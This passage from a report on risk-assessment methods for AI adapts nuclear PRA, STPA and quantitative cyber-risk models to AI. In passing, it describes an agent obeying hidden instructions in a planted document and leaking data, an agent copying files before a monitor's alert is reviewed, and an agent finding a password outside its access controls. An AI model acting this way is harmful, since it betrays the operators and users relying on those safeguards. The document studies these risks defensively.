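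Robust decision making (RDM) can show that a policy is fragile, but not that it is safe. A false alarm wastes some time and perhaps leads to an unnecessary precaution. But a policy that passes ten thousand runs has passed only in futures that one set of equations can produce. If in those equations AI affects workers only by automating their tasks, no number of runs will reveal a problem caused by AI systems manipulating voters.

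Climate researchers have tried to reduce dependence on any single model by varying the equations as well as the inputs. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembled 100 model structures from published work, found the best policy for each and tested all 100 policies in every structure. It then selected the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which, as the title indicates, called for faster emission cuts. AI researchers could use the same procedure, but they have far fewer published models, and several of those share the same assumptions about computing power.

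Even a single doubtful model can clarify a disagreement. In Gan's first paper, extra computing power for safety research has to come from either customers or capability research. If additional AI services lose their value to customers quickly enough, capability research should give up the computing power; otherwise, customers should. Gan treats this rate of decline as a choice about how to value services, so two officials who disagree about who should give up computing power may disagree about values, even if they think their dispute is about AI.

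The objection is therefore much stronger for some policies than for others. The models in the water and insurance studies mostly tracked where water goes or who pays which part of a loss. A study of the retraining scheme could be built similarly from data on wages, benefits and course fees, with layoffs as the main uncertainty. A study of a pause would need equations for how rival countries respond, whether companies move their work elsewhere and how much safety research achieves in the meantime. Its results could easily depend more on those equations than on any feature of the pause itself.

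## Nuclear risk assessment adapted to AI systems

In the early 1970s the United States was building dozens of large reactors, but meltdowns had been too rare for nuclear engineers to work out their frequency from past accidents. The engineers instead used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts.

### Fault trees and event trees

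A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a reactor's emergency cooling needs at least one of two pumps, and both draw water through the same valve. Cooling fails if both pumps fail or the valve sticks. The analyst joins the pumps with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities of failure. If each pump fails independently once in 100 times, both fail once in 10,000. An OR gate joins the pair of pumps to the valve. The chance that at least one of several independent events happens is one minus the chance that none does, so if the valve sticks once in 1,000 times, cooling fails with probability 1 − (0.9999 × 0.999), or about 0.0011. For events this rare, adding the probabilities gives almost the same answer.

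Minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident. This tree has two: the valve failing alone, and both pumps failing together. The valve contributes about ten times as much risk as the pumps, so adding a third pump would reduce the total risk very little.

An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safeguard works. For example, if a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the cooling fails after 0.11% of bursts, and the containment building fails in 10% of meltdowns, radioactivity escapes about once in nine million years. Fault trees supply the probabilities at the branches.

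*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews these techniques and sketches an AI example of each. One event tree starts with the release of a model that writes convincing phishing messages, then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the new attack, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The review also covers bow-tie diagrams, which put a fault tree to the left of a central event and an event tree to the right. If the central event is losing control of an AI agent, limits on the agent's computing power go on the left, as prevention, and an international shutdown protocol goes on the right, to reduce the damage.

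A fault tree for an election destabilised by disinformation shows how hard it can be to specify how events combine. The tree has four events: AI makes convincing fakes AND human overseers miss them OR targeted advertising delivers them to persuadable voters OR a platform's algorithm amplifies them. If each event has an independent 10% chance and the AND joins only the first two, the election is destabilised about 20% of the time, sometimes without any convincing fakes. If destabilisation instead requires convincing fakes and at least one of the other three events, the figure is 2.7%. The example is only a sketch, but an engineer can settle the equivalent question about a reactor by inspecting the pipes.

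### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of both fault trees and event trees, according to Jackson and colleagues. A team led by MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen analysed two American plants and applied the results to a fleet of 100 reactors. The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most meltdowns would kill few people. It put the annual chance of an accident in the fleet quickly killing 1,000 or more people at about one in a million. The study's summary compared this with the chance of a meteorite killing as many.

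The Commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group endorsed fault trees and event trees and recommended using them more widely. But it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it was sure that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. It also criticized the statistics, had trouble following the calculations and thought the summary described the report poorly. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

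Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had been the regulators' main concern. The study had identified roughly the right kind of accident, although nobody could vouch for its estimate of the overall probability.

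The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's predicted rate, they should have had about one meltdown accident. They have had three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which destroyed five reactor cores. If the predicted rate were correct, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%. The record therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the estimate was too low, perhaps by a factor of three to five.

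The comparison is also a little unfair, because Chernobyl was a Soviet design very different from the two plants in the study. American reactors have had one major meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and at the predicted rate the chance of at least one was 22%. Half a century of operation has therefore not shown whether the estimate was right for American reactors. An AI model that its developer replaces within a year will provide a much shorter record for testing a risk estimate.

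### Safeguards that fail together

Three cores melted at Fukushima in 2011 because one tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators. An analyst who treated the generators as independent would have considered losing so many at once practically impossible. Engineers already knew about such common-cause failures. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that damaged about 1,600 cables, including cables for safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

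One simple way to allow for this is to estimate the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause that disables all the safeguards at once. If the share is *β* and each safeguard fails with probability *p*, two safeguards fail together with probability

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

The left-hand term is the probability that a shared cause disables both safeguards, and the right-hand term is the probability that both fail separately at the same time. With *p* at 1% and *β* at 10%, the sum is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925. If the safeguards were independent, the probability of both failing would be 1 in 10,000. The table shows how often all the safeguards fail, with *p* at 1% throughout.

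| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards | Three safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

When the share is 10%, adding a third safeguard hardly helps, but reducing the share to 1% makes the original two more than five times as reliable.

Suppose a company fine-tunes one language model to make both a filter that screens requests to its chatbot and a monitor that screens the answers. Each misses one dangerous exchange in 100. If the underlying model is poor at some rare language, a request in that language may get past the filter, and the answer may get past the monitor for the same reason. It would not be surprising if such shared weaknesses caused 50% of each safeguard's misses. The monitor would then add very little, because one dangerous exchange in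 199 would get past both safeguards, compared with one in 100 if the company used only the filter.

Nuclear analysts can estimate the portion of failures that safeguards share from decades of maintenance records. An AI company could measure it by running 10,000 dangerous requests through two safeguards and counting how many get past both. If each safeguard misses 1% of requests, about one would get past both if their failures were independent, about 11 if they shared 10% of their failures, and about 50 if they shared half. The test is cheap and would be worth running before paying for a third safeguard. But the result applies only to the kinds of request tested, and attackers will look for other kinds.

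Repeated attempts make the difference larger. Someone who makes 1,000 unrelated attempts has about a 10% chance of getting past two independent safeguards at least once, but a 66% chance if a tenth of failures share a cause. Both figures are based on the assumption that attackers learn nothing from earlier attempts. Touzet and colleagues point out that an attacker's first 100 failed phishing attempts inform the 101st, so treating attempts as unrelated underestimates the risk that one eventually succeeds.

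### The PRA for AI framework

The most developed attempt to adapt probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to general-purpose AI comes from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a non-profit project. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes a framework called PRA for AI and a spreadsheet for applying it. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, also from PRA for AI, lists possible initiating events comparable to a burst pipe in a nuclear plant, including a hostile user bypassing a model's safeguards, fine-tuning that changes its behaviour, and a sudden jump in capability.

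PRA for AI begins with a taxonomy of a system's "aspects", whereas a reactor assessment can begin with the plant's drawings. The aspects fall into four categories: capabilities, such as planning and learning; domain knowledge, in subjects such as biology; affordances, which are what a system's setup lets it do, such as use tools; and impact domains, which are the people, institutions and ecosystems that could be harmed. These categories divide into ten groups and about 60 aspects.

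Assessors take each aspect or group in turn and imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, with everything else unchanged. They look for harm from things the AI does too well, such as devising a new scam, and from things it does badly, such as giving poor advice during a financial crisis. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the first kind to cause the larger harms, though many assessors will find the second kind easier to think of because it resembles ordinary software failure. Assessors can also look at how aspects interact, but 60 aspects make 1,770 pairs, so a thorough assessment could take a very long time.

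For each danger they find, assessors trace a pathway from the system to the harm. They can work forwards, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that can add outside documents to its own knowledge base. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the agent stores it. While answering a routine query, the agent retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker. Working backwards, an assessor would start with the leaked data and ask what could make the agent send it. This might also reveal a route that doesn't involve documents, such as a stolen password.

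The published example ends with the breach of confidentiality and has no score, but it can be scored using the framework's tables and some invented numbers. If there is a 50% chance that an attacker gets a document into the knowledge base this year, a 20% chance that the agent then follows it, and a 50% chance that the data gets out before anyone notices, the combined probability is 5%. This would be recorded only as the band from 1% to 10%, since Wisakanto and colleagues consider precise probabilities misleading for events without a track record. The upper limit of most likelihood bands is ten times the lower limit, so two assessors who estimate 2% and 8% would choose the same band. A loss of $50 million falls in the lowest of six severity bands, which combines with the likelihood band to give a risk level of 4 on a scale from 0 to 9.

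That result changes little when the inputs change. If the probability were 50% instead of 5%, the risk level would still be 4. A loss of $300 million would raise it only to 5. For very unlikely disasters, the table can be too sensitive. Its lowest likelihood band covers chances below one in a trillion, and the next band starts at one in 100 million, so a one-in-a-billion chance has no band. For an event that kills 500 million people, an assessor with that estimate would have to choose between a risk level of 0 and a risk level of 6.

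Assessors must record the assumptions, evidence and likely biases behind every estimate, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. This record may be the framework's most useful feature. If a company assumes that its agent has no direct internet access and later connects it to the web, a reviewer can find every score that relied on the old assumption and needs to be redone. When team members disagree substantially, they compare their reasoning and then keep the highest remaining estimate.

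The spreadsheet produces a report card showing the highest risk level in each group of aspects, along with a log of the scenarios and a table counting how many fall in each pair of bands. Reporting the highest level rather than an average keeps a single severe scenario visible. Nuclear analysts instead add up the frequencies of all the accident sequences that lead to a meltdown. Suppose ten independent pathways each have a 5% chance of killing 40,000 people. The chance that at least one does is 40%, which is level 8 in the framework's table. The report card would show 7, the level for a single pathway, so a reader who wants the total has to calculate it from the log.

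There is little evidence that the framework works in practice. Specialists from high-risk industries who reviewed early versions liked how it breaks down complicated scenarios, but asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. Wisakanto and colleagues leave studies of whether different assessors agree to future work, and concede that results may not be perfectly reproducible. In August 2025 the project's workbook page, PRA for AI, still offered an alpha version from November 2024 and listed a detailed case study of a model as upcoming. A useful and fairly simple trial would be to have five teams assess the same model separately, then compare how many levels apart their risk ratings are.

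### Parts without failure rates and paths nobody drew

Wisakanto and colleagues state the main objections to their own approach. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, find a failure rate for each and combine the rates, but nobody can do this with a neural network. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and researchers have had limited success in finding parts with separate functions.

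Testers can treat the whole model as one component and measure how often it gives a dangerous answer, but this rate depends on who is asking. A pump's failure rate doesn't depend on whether someone wants it to fail, but a chatbot that answers one dangerous question in 1,000 from ordinary users may answer far more from someone who has spent a week looking for the right wording. The chatbot's rate may also change with the next update.

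A capable AI system may also find a route to harm that isn't in the analysts' fault tree or event tree. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Suppose analysts have carefully estimated the chance that an agent breaks through a software access control, and the agent instead finds a password in an old file. Because their tree omits that route, it is in effect assigned a probability of zero. Nuclear analysts have a milder version of this problem with human operators, who can also take actions nobody planned for. The operators at Three Mile Island did so, but they were trying to keep the reactor safe.

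### STPA, a method without probabilities

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control and doesn't use failure rates. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method's four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them. Next, they draw a diagram of who or what controls what. They then ask how each command could become unsafe, and finally what could cause that.

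A controller can act unsafely by failing to give a needed command, giving a harmful one, giving one too early or too late, or stopping one too soon or continuing it for too long. At Three Mile Island, cutting back the emergency cooling was unsafe because the reactor was losing water through a valve that had stuck open. The operators didn't know this, partly because a light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. An analyst building a fault tree might enter "operator error" and look for a suitable rate, while one using STPA would examine the light, which engineers can replace.

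*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies the same process-oriented hazard analysis to AI and ends with a list of safety requirements. Analysts look for missing feedback, a controller's mistaken beliefs about the process, and faulty decision rules. They then restate each hazard as a condition the system must meet to prevent it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires safeguards to match or exceed a deployed model's capabilities at all times. If the safeguards fall short, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict what the model may do. A company that tests capabilities only before release would probably fail that requirement, since giving the model new tools afterwards could make it more capable without anyone checking.

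The method can also find accidents in which nothing breaks, which an analyst looking only for broken parts could easily miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can happen even when every component in a control loop is operating properly, and that differences in speed between people and AI make badly timed commands a particular worry. For example, a monitor might correctly flag an agent's suspicious behaviour at midnight, and an engineer might correctly review the alerts at nine in the morning. If the agent needs only an hour to copy the company's files, the safeguards fail even though both worked as planned.

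Engineers already use STPA in aviation, cars, railways and defence. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in one of its services. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small amount of work, but it relies on the company's own judgment in hindsight. The study also concerned the reliability of a service whose design its engineers could inspect, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work on an agent whose behaviour nobody fully understands.

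STPA can also miss paths to an accident. A diagram with 30 commands gives analysts 120 questions to ask, which is more systematic than waiting for somebody to think of an accident. But if an agent finds a way to send messages that isn't on the diagram, none of the questions will be about it. STPA also gives no probabilities to help decide which of the resulting requirements to pay for first, and a company following the European code of practice would still have to estimate the likelihood of harm.

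### The defence of rough numbers

Defenders of PRA can answer the complaint about parts by dividing the pathway into steps instead of dividing the model. In the poisoned-document example, the company could test how often the agent as a whole follows hidden instructions, without knowing which part of the neural network does so. It could separately test how often its security staff notice data leaving. If an outside team bypasses a safety filter in 30% of attempts, Wisakanto and colleagues would use that figure as partial evidence for one step and adjust it for how closely the test resembled a real attack. This answer is good for testable steps but much weaker for a step such as "the public loses trust in elections", where the assessors would mostly be guessing.

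They accept that the framework cannot guarantee safety or fully account for unimagined events, and recommend repeating the assessment when something important changes, such as a jump in a model's ability to deceive. They argue that a mediocre answer to the right question can be more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This supports roughly estimating a serious danger, though the total estimated risk is still only a lower bound.

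Touzet and colleagues add that numbers help people compare dangers, see which step AI makes easier, and check an estimate when new data arrives. They also warn that readers tend to give too much weight to numbers, especially precise-looking ones. The Reactor Safety Study supports both points. Its ranking of accidents proved useful within four years, but its comparison of reactor accidents with meteorites gave the public an impression of precision that the Commission later disowned.

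Several AI companies have shown more interest in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues object that a safety case requires only enough evidence to support its conclusion, so its writers may never explore all the ways the system could cause harm. Leveson similarly complains that people asked to show that something is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. Even a persuasive safety case is a poor substitute for looking for possible accidents, though a risk assessment can supply some of the evidence for one.

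All five fields that Touzet and colleagues examined (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) combine probability estimates with requirements that apply however unlikely the failure. American reactor designers, for example, must show that important safety systems would still work after any single component failed. Touzet and colleagues want research into AI whose behaviour developers can prove, because nobody can currently do this for a large neural network. Some rules about an AI system's surroundings are already possible, though. For example, an inspector doesn't need to understand an agent to check whether the computer running it has a network cable.

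STPA and PRA can also compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. Mylius suggests using STPA to check what existing methods have missed. Assessors could then assign rough probabilities to the scenarios it finds. For the chatbot with a filter and a monitor built on the same model, STPA would prompt the company to ask how it would find out that a request had got past both. The common-cause calculation would then show that replacing the monitor with one built on a different model would probably help more than adding a third copy.

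## Quantified models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cybersecurity is probably the easiest field in which to make the rough numerical estimates that defenders of PRA recommend. Attacks happen every day, police forces and security firms count some of them, and most of the harm is financial. Companies also had a method for estimating cyber losses years before chatbots could write working software.

In Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), an analyst estimates how many attempted attacks a company will face in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds (which FAIR calls vulnerability) and the damage from each success. If a clinic faces ten serious attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, and a successful attack costs €200,000, its expected loss is €100,000 a year.

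The clinic won't know any of these figures exactly, so the analyst gives each a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer randomly draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times to get a distribution of losses. The distribution is useful because the average loss may be far from the loss in almost any actual year. Even if the three figures were certain, the clinic would lose nothing in about 60% of years and at least €200,000 in the others.

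Jackson and colleagues point out that security specialists designed FAIR and similar frameworks for human attackers whose abilities change fairly slowly. Some versions also treat the inputs as unrelated. Both assumptions fail if a new AI model makes attacks cheaper, more likely to succeed and more damaging all at once.

### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, published a method that turns FAIR's question round. FAIR starts from one company and asks what attackers will cost it. SaferAI starts from one type of attack and asks what it costs all its victims in a year, first without AI and then with it. The difference comes from uplift, which is the increase in attackers' success, speed or reach that AI gives them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

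1. Choose a manageable set of attack scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities such as benchmark scores, to represent how capable AI is.
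5. Ask experts how each factor would change at each level of the indicators.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

The aim is to support claims such as "if a model scores above this level, annual damage will probably exceed $1 billion", which a regulator could compare with a limit.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. In these scenarios, amateurs divert a company's invoice payments. Small criminal groups steal data using bought passwords, or steal passwords to sell. Larger groups flood a bank's website with traffic or hold companies to ransom, with separate models for small and large companies. State-backed groups sabotage a small or a large electricity company, and one of the best-equipped state agencies steals designs from a weapons manufacturer.

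The team kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This was a sensible use of limited time, but it makes the share of scenarios showing uplift weak evidence about cybercrime in general.

Because the four factors multiply, modest changes can add up to a large one. The figures in this table are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of increase |
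|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 1.20 | 18% |
| Attempts per group per year | 100 | 130 | 1.30 | 26% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% | 1.40 | 34% |
| Damage per success | €200,000 | €250,000 | 1.25 | 22% |
| Annual damage | €10 million | €27.3 million | 2.73 | 100% |

Annual damage nearly triples, although no single row looks alarming. The last column divides up the increase as SaferAI does, using logarithms because the factors multiply. The chance of success is itself a product. If an attack has five steps that each succeed 55% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 5% of the time, and raising each step to 59% is enough to reach 7%. Errors also multiply, so an analyst who overestimates all four factors by 20% will overestimate the damage by roughly a factor of two.

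SaferAI takes the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 general objectives, such as getting into a network, moving through it and taking data out. In the model, each step either succeeds or fails completely, and an attack succeeds only if every included step does. This reduces the number of estimates needed, but it leaves out partial successes, such as an attacker who gets into a network but triggers an alert.

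### A baseline without AI

The published baseline for ransomware against small companies shows how much the third step depends on judgment. Murray and colleagues began with about 700 individuals and groups who rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations. They assumed that roughly a third of these, rounded to 200, were ten-person groups of the right skill. They then assumed that 40% of the 200 target companies of the right size, that 40% of those both lock and steal data, and that 29% of those break in by the route in the scenario. That leaves about ten groups, with a range from 1 to 40.

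Published figures for the share of attacks involving stolen data reached 96%, and sources defined the practice differently. The team chose 40% because it came from the source that most directly measured a second form of extortion. Choosing 90% would have more than doubled the number of groups.

The team settled on an estimate of 200 attempts per group per year, with a range from 75 to 500. It had calculated 150 from the working time available, 350 from reported successes and 400 from the income a group would need to stay motivated. The last two calculations assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed technically. If the real success rate were 5%, the same reported successes would imply twice as many attempts, so the errors in the success rate and the number of attempts would partly cancel. A simulation that draws the two values separately ignores this connection and may overstate the uncertainty.

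The experts received baseline chances of success ranging from 50% to 80% for the five main technical steps. Multiplying these gives an 11% chance that an attempt breaks through, close to the assumed 10%. About 30% of victims then pay. At those rates, a group making 200 attempts a year would break through about 22 times and collect six or seven ransoms.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

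SaferAI considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had an AI model mark the answers. It kept Cybench, which consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team linked each factor in a scenario to one of the two benchmarks and used the hardest task an AI system could solve as the indicator. It then compared the baseline with the best AI systems of autumn 2025 and with a hypothetical system able to solve every task.

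Using the hardest task assumes that tasks can be ordered by difficulty and that an AI system that solves one can solve all the easier ones. For Cybench, the order comes from how long the fastest human team took on each task. BountyBench doesn't record these times, so SaferAI had a language model rank 47 tasks in four ways, combined the rankings and had an expert check part of the result.

AI systems didn't solve the tasks in order of difficulty. The best published BountyBench result came from an OpenAI coding agent that had solved five tasks, the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of ranks starting from 1 that totals no more than 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and none of the harder ones, although it had solved just two of those 14, along with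 three harder tasks.

Neither benchmark tests how well an AI system deceives people. Yet the amateur phishing scenario, in which criminals write deceptive emails, had the largest estimated uplift from the AI of autumn 2025. The simulated experts based that estimate on information about AI-written emails, which is reasonable but means the benchmark score adds little. A higher score on software flaws would raise the estimated danger of phishing even if the emails were no more convincing.

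### Asking people and simulated experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments from experts and combining them. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and benchmark level, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again privately. The private second round lets experts learn from each other without having to agree in public.

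The nine specialists worked only on ransomware against small companies because estimating even one scenario takes weeks or months. Each specialist had to consider ten factors at five levels, or 50 sets of estimates.

The specialists disagreed on two questions that a better hacking benchmark would not settle. The first was whether a lack of technical skill is what holds criminals back. Some argued that a new group's main problem is being trusted, since one large ransomware organisation had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI can't do much to make a new group trusted. Others expected new groups to work without such a partner. The second was whether existing groups would use the time AI saved to attack more companies, because more attacks would attract more police attention.

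Some answers were odd. One specialist gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI. The correlation between distance from the group's average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine, although people far from the average might be expected to give wider ranges.

SaferAI gave all nine experts equal weight. A well-known alternative, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, weights experts by their accuracy on questions from their field whose answers the organisers already know. Suppose each expert gives ten ranges that should each have a 90% chance of containing the true answer. Anna's ranges contain nine of the answers and Ben's contain four. If Ben's ranges really had a 90% chance each, four or fewer would contain the answer only about once in 6,800 tries, so he gets almost no weight. Cooke's method also rewards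 narrow ranges, since anyone can capture the true answer by giving a very wide range.

It is hard to find suitable questions for testing experts on AI. Someone who knows how many hospitals paid ransoms in 2024 understands the crime but may not know what a stronger AI model would change. Questions about the effects of a model released last year would test this more directly, if anyone had measured those effects. Weighting experts by their stated confidence would be easier but probably worse, because it rewards overconfidence.

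For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used simulated experts. It had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, reason through each factor in five professional roles, such as malware analyst and network defender. One human specialist then checked the uplift estimates for implausible values. SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario that the nine people had assessed, to compare the two sets of estimates.

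The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amounts of money were often much lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. When the estimates were multiplied together, the total increase in risk was far higher for the human estimates, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other, as expected when one language model plays all five. They sometimes predicted less harm from an AI system that could solve harder tasks.

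Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The close match on probabilities is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because a probability that starts at 80% can rise by at most 20 percentage points, which leaves little room for disagreement. Jackson and colleagues are also concerned that language models are estimating the danger of language models. Testing simulated experts with Cooke's method would help, as long as the answers to the test questions became known only after the model was trained. Otherwise the model might reproduce them from its training data.

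### What the nine models estimate

AI available in autumn 2025 raised the expected annual damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and AI able to solve every benchmark task raised it considerably further. Murray and colleagues found no consistent difference in how much AI helped weak and strong attackers. They found hardly any sign that AI would let ransomware criminals move on to larger victims. The number of groups attacking large electricity companies rose relative to the number attacking small ones, but successful attacks on the large companies rose less.

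The ranges around these results are wide. SaferAI reports the ratio of average damage with AI to average damage without it, along with the range covering the middle half of the simulated results. For the human estimates of ransomware damage, the average lies above that range. Fewer than a quarter of the simulated results reach the average, because a minority with very high damage raise it. The range also grows as AI improves, since the specialists were estimating the effects of systems that nobody had yet seen.

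In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI of autumn 2025 appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts suggested that unreliable tools might slow down skilled attackers, but the calculation itself also contributed. For quantities such as the number of attacks, SaferAI fits a distribution with an average of

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

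Suppose the baseline number of attacks is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 5 to 65, with an average of 18.3. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely number to 12, with a range from 8 to 16 and an average of 12. The average has fallen by a third even though the most likely number has risen by a fifth, only because the expert expressed less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues noticed that their simulated experts often narrowed the ranges like this, so the apparent reductions are weak evidence about real attackers. A simple fix would be to ask for the change from the baseline, such as "10% to 40% more attacks", and apply it to the whole baseline distribution.

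Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers and suggest using them for comparisons, such as which safeguard to pay for first. Comparisons are usually safer because an error that affects every option equally cancels out, but the errors here may not be equal. The paper found that the number of attempts was not the main cause of rising damage in any scenario. That finding relies on simulated experts who, in the one scenario that human experts also answered, gave much lower estimates than the humans for quantities but not for probabilities. A security team that relied on it might spend too little on handling more attacks.

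### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

Several AI companies have promised extra precautions once a model reaches a certain level of danger, but they often define that level with words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A few have used numbers. Magic, which develops AI for programming, specified a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks, and an early OpenAI framework specified a doubling of attackers' productivity, a threshold OpenAI later dropped. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using a Bayesian network to calculate the probability that a model has crossed such a threshold.

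A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each quantity that depends on others. SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks in which benchmark scores affect a chain of attack steps. Jackson, Raman and colleagues want theirs to include more of what surrounds an attack, especially the defenders.

Their phishing example shows why defenders matter. They cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in AI-written emails tailored to them, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The same study found that an AI model could detect 97.25% of phishing emails without false alarms. If everyone had that filter and it worked equally well on tailored emails, only about 1.5% of those emails would lead to a click. Leaving the filter out of a model would therefore change the result from AI making people safer than before to AI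 making phishing more than four times as effective. The real effect is probably somewhere in between, because many people won't have the filter and criminals will try to get past it.

A network can also represent the link between attack and defence. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all phishing emails are convincing and half of all companies have updated their filters. The chance that an employee opens an email then depends on both how convincing the email is and whether the company has updated its filters.

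| | Old filter | Updated filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email | 4% | 1% |
| Convincing email | 12% | 3% |

If how convincing an email is and whether the filter has been updated are unrelated, employees open 5% of the emails on average. But companies that receive convincing emails have more reason to update their filters. If 80% of convincing emails and only 20% of ordinary ones meet an updated filter, the average falls to 4.1%, even though half of the filters are still old. The analyst can also work backwards from an opened email, which has a 59% chance of being a convincing one. When new evidence arrives, such as a survey showing that more companies have updated, the analyst changes one entry and the computer recalculates the rest.

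The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop. This is a serious limitation for modelling cyberattacks, because convincing emails lead companies to update their filters, which leads criminals to change their emails. An analyst can work around it by drawing a separate copy of the network for each month, so that this month's filters affect next month's emails, but modelling a year then requires twelve copies and estimates for all the links between them.

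The tables also grow quickly. With two causes that each have two states, the phishing table has four entries. With five causes that each have four states, it has 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. If the outcome also has four states, each combination needs three separate probabilities, which makes 3,072 numbers for one quantity in the diagram. SaferAI's specialists needed weeks to provide 50 sets of estimates. Analysts can reduce the number by assuming, for example, that each cause acts separately, but this loses some of the dependence that made the network attractive.

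Jackson, Raman and colleagues built only small illustrative networks and concede that no standard method exists for turning test results into the probabilities a network needs. They also warn that security companies, which supply much of the data on phishing, may exaggerate the threats their products address. So far the proposal is better developed for organising evidence than for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. A full network would still not determine how much risk society should accept, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question statistics can't answer.

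### Dependence and saturated benchmarks

SaferAI's model partly accounts for dependence between the steps of an attack. Its experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, and each simulated result uses a single expert's answers, so optimists' estimates aren't mixed with pessimists'. But the simulation seems to draw each step separately within that expert's ranges, which would miss errors that the steps share. For example, an expert who overestimates how well benchmark skills carry over to real networks will probably be wrong about every step in the same direction.

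Treating the uncertainties about each step of an attack as independent underestimates the risk if they share a cause. If an expert thinks each of five steps is equally likely to have a 40% or an 80% chance of success, the average chance of overall success is 7.8% when the uncertainties are independent and 16.9% when they all depend on the same unknown. Adding one variable for how well benchmark skills carry over to real attacks would capture much of this effect.

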